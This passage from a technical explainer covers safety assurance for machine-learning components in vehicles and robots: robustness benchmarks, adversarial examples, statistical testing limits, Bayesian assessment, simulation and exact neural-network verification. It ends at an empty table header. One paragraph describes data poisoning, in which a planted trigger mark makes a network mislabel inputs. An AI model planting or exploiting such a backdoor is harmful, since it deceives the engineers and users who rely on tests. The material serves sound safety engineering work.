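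The copies failed in different ways because the training data were consistent with more than one rule, and the random seed determined which rule each copy learned. Distribution shift alone does not explain the difference, because if the data had favored a single wrong rule, every copy should have learned it and failed in the same way. An engineer who retrains a network with a new seed and gets the same test score may therefore have a component that behaves differently in rain.

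Six years after those experiments, test scores still do not show how a model will behave under stress. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Two models each completed 95% of simulated tasks in normal conditions. Under disturbances such as blurred images and delayed commands, one completed 57% and the other 50%. The two models differ in design as well as training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chance.

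Engineers also cannot rely on methods that estimate the loss of accuracy from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed when the training data contained strong misleading correlations.

### Shortcuts, adversarial examples and poisoned data

A classifier can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal connection to it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks also predicted cancer in the test data, so the test score did not reveal the problem. An obstacle detector might learn to associate pedestrians with zebra crossings and overlook those who cross elsewhere.

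If engineers anticipate a shortcut, they can add training examples in which it fails, such as pedestrians away from crossings and crossings without pedestrians. Results for shortcuts that nobody anticipated are mixed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that training two vision-language models on many kinds of shortcut improved their accuracy on kinds absent from the training data but reduced it on ordinary images.

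An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake, such as the picture of a school bus that AlexNet labelled an ostrich. Such examples exist partly because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a classifier adds up three million pixel values, each with a weight of +*w* or −*w*, and compares the total with a threshold. Changing every value by a tiny amount η in the direction of its weight moves the total by 3,000,000η*w*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 1,700η*w*. The classifier may therefore tolerate ordinary noise but fail on a chosen change of the same size. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in roughly this way.

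The training data contain hardly any images with such carefully chosen changes, so they do little to determine how the classifier labels those images. D'Amour and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified network. A small shift in the inputs could triple the error of one trained network while barely affecting another with the same test error. Adversarial images made for one real network often fool others too, so chance cannot be the whole explanation. Networks trained on similar data must share some weaknesses, perhaps because they rely on the same fragile features.

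Researchers usually study adversarial examples in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Verifiers can sometimes prove that no such change to a given image will alter the network's classification of it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls such threat models narrow and artificial, since the disturbances that occur in practice are rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

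An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a weakness in the network instead of having to find one, an attack known as data poisoning. The attacker might add examples in which a particular mark always accompanies a wrong label, so that the network learns to predict that label from the mark. The network then behaves normally on inputs without the mark, so its error rate on test data that lack the mark will not reveal the attack.

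### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar inputs

In a closed loop, the controller's output moves the machine, and the movement changes what the sensors measure next. A mistake can therefore cause a distribution shift. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of careful drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. If it steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge, where the camera captures the road from an angle that is rare in the recordings. The network is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further out.

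A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step while the car is in familiar states, and let the drive last *T* steps. If the network always recovered, it would make εT mistakes on average. In the worst case, one mistake leads to a mistake at every later step. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε, and it then costs *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes, so the expected total is at most

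$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

As an illustration, with a mistake rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 steps (100 seconds at ten steps a second) is 0.1 with recovery and up to 50 without it. Real systems fall in between, because a network that has seen some drifting cars can often steer back.

The emergency brake is also part of a closed loop, even though it does not steer. Careful drivers slow down when they see a pedestrian in the distance, so their recordings contain few images of a pedestrian close in front of a fast car. If the classifier misses the pedestrian early, the car keeps its speed, and the next images are of this rare kind. The misses are therefore not independent, and a classifier that misses 10% of images may miss ten in a row more often than the once in 10¹⁰ times that independence would imply.

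Engineers can reduce the problem by collecting data from the states that the controller itself reaches. The National Academies describe a common two-stage procedure in which people first operate the machine and early versions of the controller then gather more examples. Letting an unfinished controller make mistakes may require a special test track or a realistic simulator. Each retrained controller may reach new states, so engineers often have to repeat the collection.

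*RoboSeed* (2026) gives some indication of how much unfamiliar states matter. A robot model succeeded in 96.75% of standard simulated tasks, but in only 61% when the robot started from a different position and 95% when the lighting changed. This is only indirect evidence of compounding errors, because the benchmark's designers chose the new positions rather than the robot reaching them through its own mistakes, and those positions may simply be harder.

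### Larger models and more varied data

There is good evidence that training on larger, broader datasets reduces these failures. Foundation models are large networks whose very broad training data includes fog, night and unusual camera angles, so fewer conditions should be new to them. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network that had first trained on about 300 million images. Its accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. But chance still affected its accuracy. On images with very low contrast, the standard deviation between copies was about 20 times that on ordinary images.

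Part of the improvement comes from training data that already included the supposedly new conditions. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, is good at recognising objects in drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that a version trained only on natural photographs did much worse at this, and concludes that the original did well because its training data included artistic images. This is still useful to engineers, because it means that adding the right examples works. It also means that a good score under one kind of shift is weak evidence of how a model will perform under a kind missing from its training data.

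In robot benchmarks from 2026, models handled some changes in conditions but often failed under others. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that six models largely coped with changes in lighting, but their average success rate was 58% when the camera moved and 60% when the robot changed. Chen and colleagues tested seven models, which completed 79–97% of tasks in normal conditions and 40–63% under disturbances, with the same model doing best in both.

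In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), training on visual disturbances did not protect models from faults that left the camera images unchanged. The tests changed only the robot's hardware and setup, such as its camera mounting, motor strength or table height. The success rate of nine models fell from 93% to 77% under medium changes and to 51% under the largest.

These tests were all simulated, and their designers chose the severity of the disturbances, so the figures are not failure rates for robots in use. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports similarly uneven results with a real robot. After training with several cameras, the robot placed headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts with a camera in a new position. Training the model to choose consistent movements across views raised this to 14. With the same method, the robot succeeded in all 30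 attempts at a task with a laptop lid.

Results for driving look better on average. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded scenes. The model predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points. Dense simulated fog increased the average distance between these points and the path actually driven from 2.00 to only 2.09 metres.

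Some scenes changed more than the average. In 47% of scenes, fog moved the predicted path by more than 5 metres combined across all 64 points, which corresponds to about 0.6 metres at each point. Some of this is ordinary instability, since even faint image noise moved 19% of the paths that much. Many of the changed paths may have been as safe as the originals. The model did not drive the car in this test, so its errors could not compound.

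More varied data would solve the problem completely if they covered every operating condition in the right proportion, with enough examples of each. But the National Academies point out that a broader training set makes it harder to say which conditions a model has covered.

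## How much testing it takes to show that errors are rare

Engineers can also measure a finished classifier's error rate by testing it on new cases from its operating conditions and counting the mistakes. This method doesn't depend on how the classifier reaches its answers, so it works the same way for a neural network, a conventional program or a human driver. However, it requires many cases when the tolerable error rate is very low.

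### The rule for failure-free tests

As in the PAC calculation, a classifier with error rate *p* gets *n* independent cases right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. For a failure-free test to support the claim that the error rate is below *p* with confidence 1 − δ, this probability must be at most δ. Therefore

$$(1-p)^n\le\delta,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

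For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the test needs about 3/*p* cases without a failure. For 99%, it needs about 4.6/*p*. Here, 95% confidence means that a classifier exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

The emergency brake may miss at most one obstacle in a million, so the test needs three million encounters without a miss. At one encounter every ten hours, that is 30 million hours of driving, and the brake's maximum permitted failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same number of hours for SIL 3, which has the same maximum rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need 34 years. A million customers' cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would need only five weeks, but the customers would bear the risk.

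A classifier has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of one in ten million, it would still have a 26% chance of missing at least one of the three million obstacles. A test that allows one miss needs about 4.7 million encounters, and a test that allows two needs about 6.3 million.

Ladkin lists strict conditions for this kind of calculation. The test inputs must have the same distribution as those in later use, and the testers must detect every failure. Hidden influences can also invalidate the result. In one of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it malfunctioned soon after they switched on a GPS jammer. The cases must also be independent, so a hundred images of the same pedestrian count as one encounter.

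Retraining produces a different classifier, so testing starts again unless engineers can justify carrying over the older evidence. They can replay recorded encounters through the new version, but the recordings are no longer a fair test if engineers used them to train it or to choose it over other versions. Recordings also cannot show where the car would have gone if the new version had made it brake at a different moment.

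### Why testing cannot reach aviation's targets

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to flight software required to have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10¹⁰ hours, on average, before failing.

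| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Even the times in the table are too short for a convincing result, since one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. A test with no failures would have to run three times as long to give 95% confidence.

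They also converted the requirement into an error rate per input. A program that reads its sensors ten times a second processes 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so

$$p=\frac{10^{-9}}{10\times 3600\times 10}\approx 2.78\times10^{-15}\text{ per input}$$

This calculation assumes that a single wrong output causes the system to fail. The limit for the emergency brake is far less strict because it applies to whole encounters.

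Fixing bugs during the test does not shorten it enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing six bugs had cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Redundant versions of a program do not solve the problem either, because engineers would have to show that the versions almost never fail together.

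Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

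Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer should expect after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure. Starting from a prior distribution that represents ignorance of the failure rate, they get

$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only a 1 in 11 chance of another ten thousand. The observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more.

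To conclude more from a short test, an observer must already have strong grounds for confidence. A developer's record provides only limited grounds. If ten earlier projects all met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives an 11/12 chance that the next one will too. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such a record with a test helps only slightly. Another option is to design the system to tolerate less reliable software. They cite draft British guidance for nuclear plants that would never let designers assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, and a proof about the whole system can use such a modest bound.

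### Road deaths and driverless mileage

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was US drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The distances below are for 95% confidence.

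| What the test is to show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

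The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will succeed. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale, at least with respect to deaths and injuries.

Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would have passed 275 million in early July.

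This distance is enough to compare injury rates. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, because a fleet that averaged more than about nine such crashes over this distance would rarely have as few as three.

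Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and other researchers can check. The comparison with human drivers is less certain, because people do not report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters. The benchmark also excludes freeways. The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

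Waymo's data do not yet support a similar claim about deaths. The company's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. Driving 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. The national death rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it may not be the right benchmark for city streets.

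Still, it is now feasible to show that driverless cars cause fewer deaths. The 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's table is based on an improvement of only 20%. If the true death rate were 80% below that of human drivers, a test of 580 million miles would have about an 87% chance of showing that it was lower. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

A fleet's good record does not give the error rate of any classifier in it, because other sensors and software may correct the classifier's mistakes. The record also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. The distance is too short for the emergency brake, because 271.3 million miles at 25 miles per hour take about 11 million hours, roughly a third of the 30 million needed.

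Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against using disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software, as a quicker measure of safety than crashes. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, but their number can fall without the car becoming safer, because safety drivers may pay less attention as the software improves and fail to take over when they should. A falling trend also does not show that the latest update was an improvement.

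### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it on the road, and Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. But when failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a full distribution. If they choose one for mathematical convenience, they add assumptions they have no evidence for.

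Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts of the prior that an assessor can defend. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the assessor is 90% confident that a driverless car's rate of fatal events per mile is no higher than the developers' target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also believes that the rate cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵, because even perfect software cannot prevent every tyre failure. The aim is to show that the rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

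Infinitely many priors agree with these beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the claim the least support after *n* miles without a death. Let θ be the confidence in the target (here 0.9), ε the target and *p* the rate in the claim. The worst prior places the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the target. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where the claim is false but a car has the best chance of surviving the test anyway. Bayes' theorem then gives

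$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Any other prior that fits the stated beliefs gives at least this much confidence. Setting the confidence to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives

$$n\approx\frac{\ln\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

With θ = 0.9, the car needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With θ = 0.1, it needs 476 million.

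In an illustrative calculation for the emergency brake, 90% prior confidence that the miss rate is below 10⁻⁸ would reduce the test from three million encounters to about 755,000, or 7.5 million hours. With 50% prior confidence, the test would be almost as long as under the ordinary rule. With 95%, the formula requires no testing, because the assessor already has the required confidence. The saving comes entirely from the prior belief, so it is justified only if there is good evidence for that belief.

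Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. An image classifier alone provides much weaker evidence, because the record of networks that misclassify one image in 200 can't justify 90% confidence in a miss rate of 10⁻⁸.

The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the target ε. If the assessor's only belief about low rates is that the rate is probably below ε, the worst prior places all of that probability at ε, and no number of failure-free miles can move it lower. A claim only slightly weaker than the target requires a very long failure-free test, because *p* − ε is close to zero.

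Failures greatly increase the mileage required. With one death, showing at 95% confidence that the fatality rate is below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile takes 3.9 billion miles under the 90% prior belief. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all rates as equally likely would require 1.15 billion. The conservative analysis requires more because its worst-case prior depends on the test results as well as the stated beliefs.

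An extension of the method lets engineers reuse evidence for a new version of the software or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version drove, because the assessor is no longer directly 90% confident that the new version meets the target.

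A longer failure-free record for the old version can eventually lengthen the test the new version needs. After enough failure-free miles, the most likely explanation may be that the old version was exceptionally safe. The assessor's remaining doubt is that the new version may be worse than the old one, and the old version's exceptional safety is not evidence against that.

### Logs that do not record the type of error

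A log may record that a classifier failed without recording whether it missed an obstacle or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad (2026) proved in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a conservative analysis of such a log can be dangerously optimistic, even when the claim concerns only the total error rate.

They consider a monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car continue or to intervene. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total error rate is below a strict target and certain that the rate is not zero. These beliefs are compatible with a prior in which every monitor that meets the target sometimes misses a danger but never raises a false alarm. Under that prior, a single false alarm proves that the monitor does not meet the target, so confidence falls to zero and no later success can restore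 it.

If the log records only "one failure", it could have been a miss, which even a good monitor might produce. Confidence then recovers after a finite number of successes. With less information, the assessor reaches a more favourable conclusion, even though each analysis uses the worst prior for its own data.

The gap remains large when the assessor can also rule out monitors that never make one of the two errors. In one example, both error probabilities are at least 10⁻¹⁵, and a monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, the monitor needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions if the log records the type of failure, but only about a thousandth as many if the type is not recorded. If there have been no failures, not recording the type makes no difference.

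The worst priors are extreme, and the size of the gap depends on a minimum error probability that is hard to estimate, so these results do not mean that a real assessor's conclusion would be wrong by a factor of a thousand. An assessor with incomplete logs can avoid the problem by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of misses and false alarms and using the lowest result.

The emergency brake needs detailed logs anyway, because its limit applies only to misses. If the car brakes and no collision follows, it can be hard to tell whether the braking prevented one or was unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad do not model mistakes in that reconstruction.

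Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens when the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent. In their example, a growing run of successes at first increases confidence but eventually reduces it towards zero. A very long run might mean only that the car has been in easy conditions, where even a poor monitor rarely fails.

### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Simulation can skip the uneventful hours between encounters. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for one that receives ten a second. They thought this was little help for flight control, which needs a constant stream of inputs, but an emergency brake needs to respond to obstacles only occasionally. If each simulated encounter lasts ten seconds, three million simulations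 would take just under a year on one computer, or about eight hours on a thousand. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven just over 20 million on public roads.

Rare-event sampling reduces the number of simulated cases by choosing dangerous ones more often than they occur on the road. In importance sampling, each failure then receives a smaller weight to correct for this. If scenario *x* has probability *r*(*x*) on the road and *s*(*x*) in the simulation, the estimated miss rate is

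$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{misses}}\frac{r(x_i)}{s(x_i)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one encounter in 100,000 involves a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at night, and that the classifier misses 5% of these pedestrians and nobody else. Its overall miss rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so ordinary sampling would need about 100 million encounters to produce 50 misses. If half the simulated encounters are of this kind, 2,000 are enough, and each miss has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing the total weight, 10⁻³, by 2,000 gives the correct miss rate. When engineers do not know which scenarios are dangerous, the cross-entropy method can search for them by running the simulation in rounds and choosing more cases like those that came closest to failure.

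The estimate depends on the assumed frequencies being accurate. If these pedestrians are ten times as common as the engineers think, the true miss rate is five times the brake's limit. The other 1,000 encounters in the example also provide very little evidence, because even if the classifier misses none of them, the engineers can conclude from the failure-free rule only that its miss rate in all other scenarios is probably below 0.3%. The very low total therefore depends on already knowing that those scenarios are safe. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need a validated simulation model, detailed data or a complete prior.

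The simulated images and movements must also be realistic. Even if engineers could reproduce every real encounter in the simulator, the classifier might miss a real obstacle but detect its simulated copy. The real miss rate could exceed the simulated one by at most the share of encounters in which this happens. To show by direct comparison that this share is below one in a million, engineers would need three million real encounters without such a case, as many as in the original road test. Other evidence about the simulator could reduce that number, but it would need its own justification.

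Simulation is more reliable for finding failures than for showing that they are rare. If a system fails to detect a simulated pedestrian, engineers can recreate the scene with a dummy on a test track to check whether the problem is real. Successful simulations can also help justify a prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, provided the assessor allows for errors in the simulator.

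## How a trained neural network is verified exactly

A trained neural network is a fixed function, so a question such as "can any input in this set produce an output in that set?" has a definite answer, which a verifier can try to find.

### The verification query

A query consists of a network *f*, a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition describes a set of inputs, *P*, and the postcondition describes a set of acceptable outputs, *Q*. The property to prove is

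$$f(x)\in Q\quad\text{for every } x\in P$$

A counterexample is an input in *P* whose output lies outside *Q*, and anyone can confirm one by running the network on it.

Local robustness is a query of this kind. Suppose the emergency brake's classifier computes one score for "obstacle" and one for "clear", and engineers have a recorded image of a pedestrian. The precondition allows each pixel value to differ from the recorded one by at most a small amount ε. The postcondition requires the "obstacle" score to be higher than the "clear" score. With a hundred classes, the correct class must score higher than each of the other 99.

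If a network's inputs are a few physical quantities, such as speeds and distances, an engineer can write a precondition that covers every speed between two limits, rather than only inputs near a recorded one.

### Cases in which the network is linear

Most networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a number *z*, and outputs ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). If *z* is positive, the unit is active and outputs *z*; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

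If it is known which ReLU units are active, the network reduces to a single linear formula. Linear programming, a standard and fast method, can then determine whether any input in *P* breaks the property. But a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verifiers therefore try to show that most units cannot change state anywhere in *P*, so that only the others need separate cases.

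### Bounds on each unit

The simplest way to do this is interval bound propagation. The verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. A unit whose *z* ranges from 2 to 5 is always active, and one whose *z* ranges from −4 to −1 is always inactive. A unit whose range includes both negative and positive values is undecided.

A network with two units shows how this works and where it fails. Let

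$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

for *x* between −1 and 1, and let the property be that *f*(*x*) is at most 1.5. The property is true, because *f*(*x*) is the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1. Interval propagation finds that each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so it proves nothing. The bound is too high because intervals ignore the connection between the units. The first reaches 1 only at *x* = 1 and the second only at *x* = −1.

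Splitting on the sign of *x* solves the problem. If *x* is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and *f*(*x*) = −*x*, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, which proves the property.

Linear bound propagation can often avoid the split. It bounds each unit by straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the connection between units. If *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, then

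$$\alpha z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, *l* = −1 and *u* = 1 for both units, so the first outputs at most (*x* + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, *x* cancels and leaves exactly 1.

Some properties need both techniques. The function

$$g(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

rises to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5 and then falls again. Suppose the property is that *g*(*x*) is at most 0.6 for *x* between −1 and 1. The second unit has a minus sign, so the verifier needs a lower bound on it and may choose α. The best choice is α = 1/4, which gives an upper bound of 0.75 on *g* and leaves the property undecided. After a split on the sign of *x*, both units are inactive in the negative half and *g* is 0. In the positive half the first unit is exactly *x*, and α = 1/2 now gives an upper bound of 0.5.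 The property is proved after one split.

### Branch and bound

In branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds for the current set of inputs and closes the case if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, usually by starting from a random input and changing it step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. If that fails too, the verifier splits the case in two, either by fixing an undecided unit as active in one and inactive in the other, or by cutting an input's range in half. It repeats these steps on each new case until it has an answer.

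For a ReLU network, splitting on units eventually ends, because each split fixes at least one unit as active or inactive. Once all the units in a case are fixed, linear programming can solve it exactly. The method is therefore complete in principle, although it may run out of time before it finishes.

One split often determines the state of many other units, because the narrower ranges carry through to later layers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced an early verifier of the same name and found that after it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined the rest.

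### Why some queries take too long

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a counterexample is an NP-complete problem. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the aim is to make every clause true at once. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, computes "not *q*" as 1 − *q*, and represents each clause as

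$$1-\text{ReLU}\big(1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big)$$

Extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1. The network computes a value for each clause, which is 1 if at least one of the clause's three terms is true and 0 if none is. It then adds these values, and the verifier must determine whether the total can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that answered every query quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems in planning and design that have no known fast general method.

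NP-completeness also requires that a counterexample be quick to check. It can be checked by running the network on it, which is quick as long as the counterexample's numbers are not too long to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proved that this condition can be met, a step missing from the original argument.

Verification remains hard even when the network has a simple structure. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows this for networks with just one layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves it for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

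These worst-case results imply that every complete verifier will be very slow on some queries, unless many other hard problems also turn out to be easy. Each additional undecided unit can double the number of cases. A particular query may still be easy, and the bounds settle many queries without any splitting.

The worst case depends heavily on the number of inputs. With one input and one hidden layer of *n* units, each unit switches at no more than one point, so the network has at most *n* + 1 linear pieces instead of 2ⁿ. With *d* inputs and *k* hidden layers of *n* units each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to *n* to the power *kd*. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that going through these pieces one by one is essentially the best method in the worst case. Their proof assumes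 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about how long 3-SAT takes. Because *d* is in the exponent, a network with five inputs can be far easier to verify than one that reads an image.

### Four kinds of verifier

Solver-based verifiers grew out of programs for solving logic puzzles. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It stores each unit's *z* and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. These verifiers also use contradictions to rule out cases without searching them. For example, if a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the first five, Reluplex undoes the last three at once instead of searching their remaining cases. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines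 this kind of reasoning with bounds on the network's units.

A mixed-integer verifier writes the whole query as an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver such as Gurobi. Each undecided unit with output *y* gets a variable *b*, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not:

$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le u\,b,\quad y\le z-l(1-b)$$

If *b* = 1, these constraints make *y* equal to *z*, and if *b* = 0, they make *y* equal to 0. The solver first lets *b* take fractional values, which gives the same upper line as linear bound propagation, and then branches on *b*. The method works well on small networks with tight bounds *l* and *u*. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi eight simple queries about two networks, with very loose bounds and a limit of four hours per query. Gurobi solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the other five, while Reluplex solved all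 eight.

Bound-propagation verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, whose development the University of Illinois leads, combine linear bounds with branch and bound. The α refers to the slopes of the lower bounding lines, which the verifier adjusts for each unit to tighten the final bound. The β refers to additional numbers that it uses to account for the splits already made. These calculations resemble the ones that run the network itself, so a graphics processor can work on many cases at once. The bounds are looser than an exact linear program would give, but the verifier can make many more splits in the same time.

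A set-based verifier passes a geometric shape through the network, layer by layer. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, use zonotopes, shapes that record how each value depends on the inputs. In the two-unit example, a zonotope represents the first unit as *x*/2 plus something between 0 and 0.5, and the second as −*x*/2 plus something between 0 and 0.5. Their sum is between 0 and 1, which proves the property. Vanderbilt University's NNV uses star sets, which add linear constraints to the shape. It can split the set at every undecided unit to calculate the exact set of possible outputs. If a property fails, this method can describe all the counterexamples instead of just one, but the number of sets may grow exponentially.

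Most leading programs combine several of these methods. On small networks, for example, α,β-CROWN can calculate the bounds itself and then use them in a mixed-integer problem.

### The collision-avoidance networks of 2017

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory for it. Its developers trained 45 networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

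Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. It has a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft would be at the same height (nine values).

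Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out wrong advice between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties with exact input ranges. The third, for example, covers every situation where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at nearly 1,000 feet per second or faster. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score.

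| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours for solved queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
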